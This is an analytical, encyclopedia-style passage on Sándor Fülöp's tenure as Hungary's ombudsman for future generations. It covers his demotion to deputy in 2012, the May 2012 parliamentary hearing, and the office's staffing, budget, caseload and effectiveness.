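Under Act CXI of 2011, Fülöp became the general commissioner's deputy responsible for the interests of future generations on 1 January 2012. He could still monitor those interests, inform the public and warn institutions of a danger, but for most other measures he depended on the general commissioner.

| Task | Fülöp as Commissioner | Fülöp as deputy |
|---|---|---|
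| Investigations | Opened and directed them himself | Could propose one to the general commissioner and take part in it |
| Findings | Issued statements in his own name | The general commissioner issued the reports |
| Draft laws | Gave his own opinion | The general commissioner gave the opinion |
| Constitutional Court | Could petition it | Could propose that the general commissioner do so |
| Lawsuits | Could intervene or sue | Had no power of his own to do either |
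| Annual report | Submitted his own to parliament | Contributed to the general commissioner's |

Work on the rights of future generations continued in the merged office, but Fülöp no longer decided what it covered. At the committee hearing of 22 May 2012, he said that he had recommended follow-up inquiries into the cases of 2011, but knew of only one that the general commissioner had ordered, on the nuclear waste store at Bátaapáti. Barnabás Hajas, a department head in the merged office, said that its staff had taken over all the unfinished cases and had written several reports on the rights of future generations, with subjects such as medicinal herbs and environmentally friendly building materials.

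The ombudsmen had lost one channel to lawmakers before the merger. A deputy state secretary at the justice ministry had tracked their proposals for legislation and regularly called them together to discuss progress. Fülöp said these meetings had stopped about nine months earlier. He added that they might resume with the general commissioner, but that he would not take part.

Opposition MPs at the hearing were critical. Benedek Jávor, the former campaigner who now chaired the committee, said that the new system gave the deputy considerably narrower powers. Katalin Szili, who had co-sponsored the first bill for the office in 2001, said she could not understand why Fülöp's work in 2011, when he was still independent, appeared as an appendix to another commissioner's report. Szabó promised to restore the office's full powers if his side had the chance. The only governing-party MP who joined the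 discussion, Béla Turi-Kovács, talked about noise, land and livestock, and did not defend the merger.

Jávor also asked how other countries had reacted. Fülöp said that they had not, because his staff had been in no hurry to tell them. The United Nations was about to hold its Rio+20 conference on sustainable development, and the draft declaration recommended ombudsmen for future generations, with Hungary as the example. He said it would look very bad if someone announced at the conference that Hungary had abolished its own ombudsman.

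Fülöp was still deputy at this hearing and resigned later in 2012. He called the presentation his last report of this kind and thanked the committee for four years of support, but did not announce a resignation or give reasons for one. The loss of his powers is the obvious explanation for his resignation, and his working conditions may have contributed. About 20 people had helped write his earlier annual reports, but he was writing the full account of 2011, roughly 400 pages, alone and did not know whether there would be money to print it.

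## Staff, money, caseload and assessments

Fülöp published two annual reports as an independent Commissioner, and most of the figures on his office's work come from them. The first covers both 2008 and 2009, because he was still recruiting staff in the autumn of 2008. The second covers 2010 and is much longer. Fülöp wrote in its preface that ministries, university departments and civic groups had sent detailed comments on the first report, and that some people read the relevant chapter before writing a complaint. He therefore meant the second report to serve as a handbook on Hungarian environmental protection as well as an account to parliament. It contains much legal argument, but its statistical tables cover only incoming work, not the outcomes of cases.

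The record is thinnest for 2011, the office's last independent year, because Fülöp's work that year appeared only in a joint report of the ombudsmen. At the committee hearing of 22 May 2012, the former environment minister Imre Szabó complained that the main part on Fülöp's office took up only pages 276 to 303 of the 346-page document, according to the minutes of the Országgyűlés, the Hungarian parliament.

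### Staff and money

Tóth Ambrusné put the full staff at 35, including 19 lawyers, two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate change expert and a medical doctor. Fülöp said his was the first Hungarian ombudsman's office to employ many experts who were not lawyers, although lawyers still made up slightly more than half. The figure of 35 was probably the number of posts rather than employees. Fülöp's first report named 31 employees at the end of 2009. In 2010, 11 people left and 13 joined, and he reported 33 employees at the end of that year.

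Fülöp attributed most of these departures to the change of government. Most of those who left went to new or reorganised state bodies, usually in senior positions. They included a deputy state secretary, a ministerial commissioner, three chiefs of cabinet and several heads of department. Fülöp had evidently recruited people whom ministries valued, and he now had former colleagues in the government he was trying to persuade. But he lost a third of his staff while many investigations were still open, and any later inquiry into those ministries might involve people who had recently worked for him.

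The office's funding was 266.8 million forints in 2009 and 259.2 million in 2010, according to Tóth Ambrusné. Fülöp reported higher spending in both years, and neither explained the difference. The four ombudsmen's shared office, the Országgyűlési Biztos Hivatala, carried unspent money over from one year to the next and received extra funds during 2010, partly for wage supplements, according to its accounts. These funds may have covered the additional spending.

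| Spending, million forints | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, bonuses and allowances | 204.9 | 193.0 |
| Employer's payroll charges | 61.2 | 51.1 |
| Other costs | 25.0 | 20.5 |
| Total | 291.0 | 264.6 |
| Share of pay and payroll charges | 91% | 92% |

The 2010 total was a little under €1 million at the time, or about 7.8 million forints (roughly €28,000) for each of the 34 posts. The largest item under other costs was 5.3 million forints for outside specialists. Foreign travel cost 2.0 million, press monitoring 1.5 million and printing 1.0 million. Fülöp could hardly have saved much without cutting staff or pay, which supports his argument that a merged office would need the same money to do the same work.

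These totals leave out general running costs and investment, which the shared office paid. Including those costs, the shared office spent 1,584.9 million forints in 2010 and had 188 filled posts at the end of the year, or 8.4 million forints per post. Fülöp's direct spending was about 17 percent of that total, and he had about 18 percent of the posts. His spending fell by 9 percent from 2009 to 2010, and the whole shared office's spending fell by 7 percent, so there is no sign in these figures that the new government singled him out for cuts.

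### Complaints and investigations

By the end of 2009, the office had received 422 complaints and opened investigations into 271 of them. It had completed 97 of these investigations (36 percent), issued statements in 37 cases and found improprieties in 26. The Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary published these figures in July 2010, and Tóth Ambrusné gave the same ones.

Tóth Ambrusné called the backlog substantial and explained that the office had to develop its structure and methods while training its staff. This explanation is reasonable for an institution that had been fully staffed for little more than a year, but site visits and the circulation of draft statements would have slowed the office even with experienced staff.

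The number of improprieties is uncertain. In the Hungarian report of February 2010, Fülöp put it at 61, although he gave the same totals for complaints, investigations and completed cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with 37 statements. He may have included draft statements, which he counted together with final ones elsewhere in the same appendix, or one statement may have settled several cases. Depending on which count is right, the office found an impropriety in either 27 or 63 percent of its completed investigations.

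Fülöp changed the statistical method for 2010 and warned that the figures for earlier years would look different. The new tables count every file the office opened, which gives 382 for 2008, 694 for 2009 and 874 for 2010. Only about a third of the 2010 files were complaints. The numbers in the right-hand column are calculated from his percentages.

| Type of file, 2010 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
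| Complaints | 36.4% | 318 |
| Public hearings | 20.5% | 179 |
| Comments on draft laws | 17.4% | 152 |
| Strategic work | 4.1% | 36 |
| Consultations | 2.5% | 22 |
| Ex officio investigations | 2.3% | 20 |
| Conferences, organisational and international matters | 5.2% | 45 |
| Other | 11.7% | 102 |

Many of these files probably involved little work. Organisers of public hearings had to notify the Commissioner, so a file on a hearing may contain only the notice. The number of files rose by 26 percent in 2010, but complaints seem to have grown more slowly, from 23 a month over about the first 18 months (422 in total) to between 26 and 27 a month in 2010 (318 in total). At the 2012 hearing, the committee's chairman, Benedek Jávor, said that submissions had increased many times over in three years. The figures up to 2010 do not show growth on that scale, particularly as 2008 was only a partial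 year.

Fülöp told the same hearing that his office had issued more than 200 statements in four years. That figure is hard to reconcile with the annual reports, which list 37 statements up to the end of 2009 and 48 for 2010, several of the latter on cases that the first report had already covered. If both counts are complete, he must have issued well over 100 statements in 2011, more than twice as many as in 2010. He may have been clearing the backlog, or his total may include opinions on draft laws, which the office sometimes also called statements.

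Fülöp's later estimate of the workload is easier to support. In *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (Lotherington, 2016), he spoke of about 200 substantial cases a year. If the office investigated the same share of complaints in 2010 as it had before, it would have opened just over 200 investigations that year.

### How often authorities accepted his arguments

The English summary of July 2010 states that the authorities accepted the office's arguments and changed their decisions in roughly half of the cases. Fülöp's own staff edited the summary, which gives no number of cases and does not define acceptance. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to all completed cases or only to those in which the office had found an impropriety.

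Five months earlier, Fülöp had given Hungarian MPs a less favourable account. He wrote that authorities disagreed with most of the statements that found an impropriety and were unwilling to change their practice. Some authorities may have given way between February and July. The staff who prepared the English version, mainly for readers abroad, may also have chosen a broader measure.

In the Hungarian report, Fülöp listed the 16 most important individual cases in which he believed he had achieved a real change. In about ten, the authority or council he had criticised accepted his view or took a step he had asked for. In Miskolc, for example, the city council amended its rules on smog alerts and sent him the draft for comment first. At Petőfibánya, the environmental inspectorate admitted that it had been wrong to let a scrap-metal yard operate without a permit.

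The other six are successes of a different kind, including the court's ban on the Borsod metal works and the amendment that followed the dispute over smog alerts in Budapest. Ten acceptances would be 38 percent of 26 findings of impropriety, but only 16 percent of 61. The list leaves out minor cases, so the true rate may have been higher, but the list fits the Hungarian account better than the English one.

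Even when authorities accepted Fülöp's statements, this did not always solve the problem. After his statement on an illegal dump at Cseket-hegy, the local notary immediately ordered the landowner to remove the waste, and the authorities reported the matter to the police. The police suspended their investigation because they could not identify who had dumped the waste.

In 2012, Fülöp made a much stronger claim about one type of case, saying that 90 percent of his statements to local councils on spatial plans had achieved a result. This claim has a better basis than the earlier estimate in one respect, because his staff had followed up on many older cases in 2011. He said the statements worked because the office had sent everyone involved so many drafts and legal opinions that the council could no longer keep the matter quiet, not because councils had any great respect for the law.

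Fülöp's 90 percent figure refers to statements that "achieved a result", which is a looser test than "accepted". For example, the council of Páty refused to follow his recommendations on its golf course, but he could still count the case as a partial success because the new planning rules did not come into force. He did not say how many statements the figure was based on or what counted as a result.

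### Judgements from inside the office

Tóth Ambrusné, who worked for the office, made the most systematic attempt to assess it, in an article published without peer review. She set out five preconditions for the office to affect the lives of future generations: freedom from political influence, suitable powers, the use of those powers, measures that could work at least in theory, and proper funding. She concluded that the outlook was promising, but acknowledged that nobody could yet measure the long-term effect, because too many other factors influence how future generations will live.

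Her evidence is uneven. She cited the caseload, 130 conferences, 353 press articles and 258 radio and television programmes to show that the Commissioner used his powers. She also gave an estimate that the press coverage had reached 84 million readers, but Hungary had only about ten million inhabitants, so this figure counts many people repeatedly. She called the funding adequate without comparing it with the workload or with the budget of any similar body.

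Her argument about independence has a more serious gap. She relied on the six-year term and on the rule that only a two-thirds majority in parliament could remove the Commissioner. These rules protected Fülöp from dismissal but left the office itself vulnerable, because a government with two-thirds of the seats, like the one elected in the year her article appeared, could change the law.

She argued more persuasively that an ombudsman of this kind worked best where decision-makers were not environmental specialists and did not have to follow specialists' advice, as when councils adopted spatial plans. Sometimes, she wrote, announcing an investigation was enough. She also considered the office essential in budget planning, but she listed the 2010 budget among the cases in which it had no effect, so her examples show only that it was needed there.

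Fülöp's view of his own record became more favourable with time. In March 2011 he already called the office's first two and a half years successful and credited it with helping to save several thousand hectares of green space, without explaining how he reached the figure. In the 2016 interview he said that the office had fulfilled all its tasks and found satisfying solutions for the majority of complaints, and that the government had wholly or partly accepted many of its legislative proposals. His first report gives the claim about legislation some support. It lists eight legislative topics, chosen to show the office's achievements, and in most of them ministries or parliament accepted at least part of what he had proposed. The claim about complaints is less consistent with the same report, in which he wrote that authorities disagreed with most of the statements that found an impropriety.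 The interviewer, John Lotherington, was a fellow trustee of the foundation that published the conversation, and did not press him on this.

### Criticism from outside

Fülöp said the environmental specialists were entirely justified in wanting his office to speak out more, but he did not intend to change his method. He pointed out that he had reacted quickly when a plan threatened immediate or irreversible harm, as with smog alerts and some spatial plans. After the red sludge disaster, however, he had decided against making a statement within days.

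The office got plenty of publicity. It counted about a thousand media appearances by the end of 2009, and its criticism of the Red Bull Air Race led to 41 news items in a week. The specialists' complaint makes more sense as a complaint about speed, because an office with 174 open investigations could not offer much support to people whose dispute would be over in a few months.

Szabó's criticism at the 2012 hearing concerned his own written request, sent eight months earlier, for an inquiry into the new government's handling of emission quotas. He thought a good team of lawyers could have dealt with his question in four or five hours. In April 2012 the ministry had told him that nobody from the Commissioner's office had contacted it about the matter.

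Szabó also said that a former member of Fülöp's staff, who had been prominent in the earlier assessment, had since become a head of department at the ministry and had created and sold quotas based on the carbon dioxide that forests absorb. Yet Fülöp's new report described that absorption as temporary and possibly problematic. Szabó asked whether the report was right to leave out the quota sales.

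Fülöp replied that he had ordered the investigation immediately but had not finished it while he was Commissioner. Putting the question in political terms, he said his office had been very critical of Szabó's ministry, but fairness did not oblige it to pursue the new government on every point where it had criticised the old one. He added that he had firmly opposed the new government on many other matters. Szabó answered that he was not asking the office to act for political reasons and only wanted it to apply the same professional standard in 2011 as in 2009. Fülöp did not respond to the point about his former employee.

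The timing partly supports Fülöp. Szabó's request must have reached him around September 2011, about three months before he lost the power to direct investigations. He had also criticised governments of both political sides, the earlier one over the 2010 budget and the later one over the constitution. But he did not explain in his answer why the ministry had heard nothing by April. Barnabás Hajas, from the merged office, said that as far as he knew the office had already replied to Szabó, and promised to find out why the reply had not arrived.

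The governing-party MP Béla Turi-Kovács disagreed with some of Fülöp's conclusions. He thought it wrong to generalise about councils sacrificing green space, because many took its protection seriously despite pressing duties. He also wanted the state to encourage livestock farming, and said that people who moved to a village should put up with cocks crowing. The committee then voted 12 to 0 that the joint report was suitable for debate in parliament, a procedural decision that did not mean it approved of Fülöp's work.

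### Whether the office represented future generations

In Fülöp's 2010 statistics, noise was the most common subject, at 17 percent of files, followed by spatial plans at 11 percent and nature conservation at 9 percent. Energy accounted for about 1 percent. Noise mainly harms people who are alive now, while decisions on energy can bind a country for decades. Because people who are not yet born cannot complain, an office that depends on complaints will tend to hear about problems like noise.

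In 2016, Lotherington asked Fülöp how the office had represented the unborn. Fülöp described his approach as more pragmatic than philosophical. He said local communities knew their own environmental problems best, and open discussion among them could filter out selfish and short-sighted interests. He also argued that people alive today have a stronger responsibility for the near future than for the distant future, because later generations will share responsibility for what comes after them.

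The argument works well for spatial plans, since a meadow that residents save from developers will also be there for their grandchildren. It is weaker where a whole community benefits from passing a burden on to later generations. Fülöp told MPs that councils sold off green land in the hope of investment, tax revenue and jobs, and that most residents had little chance of following the planning rules.

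Fülöp tried to fill the gap with research that did not depend on complaints. His office started three projects, on environmental information, climate and energy policy, and sustainable local communities, and planned for each to last his full six-year term. For the climate project, his staff calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit and still cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2050. He asked the parliamentary parties to include that target in their election programmes.

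The work with more than 30 local communities experimenting with farming, energy or waste management brought more visible results. In 2011, more than ten church leaders signed an agreement to preserve old regional fruit varieties, and over 80 church gardens were offered for planting them. When the independent office closed, all three projects had more than two years left to run.
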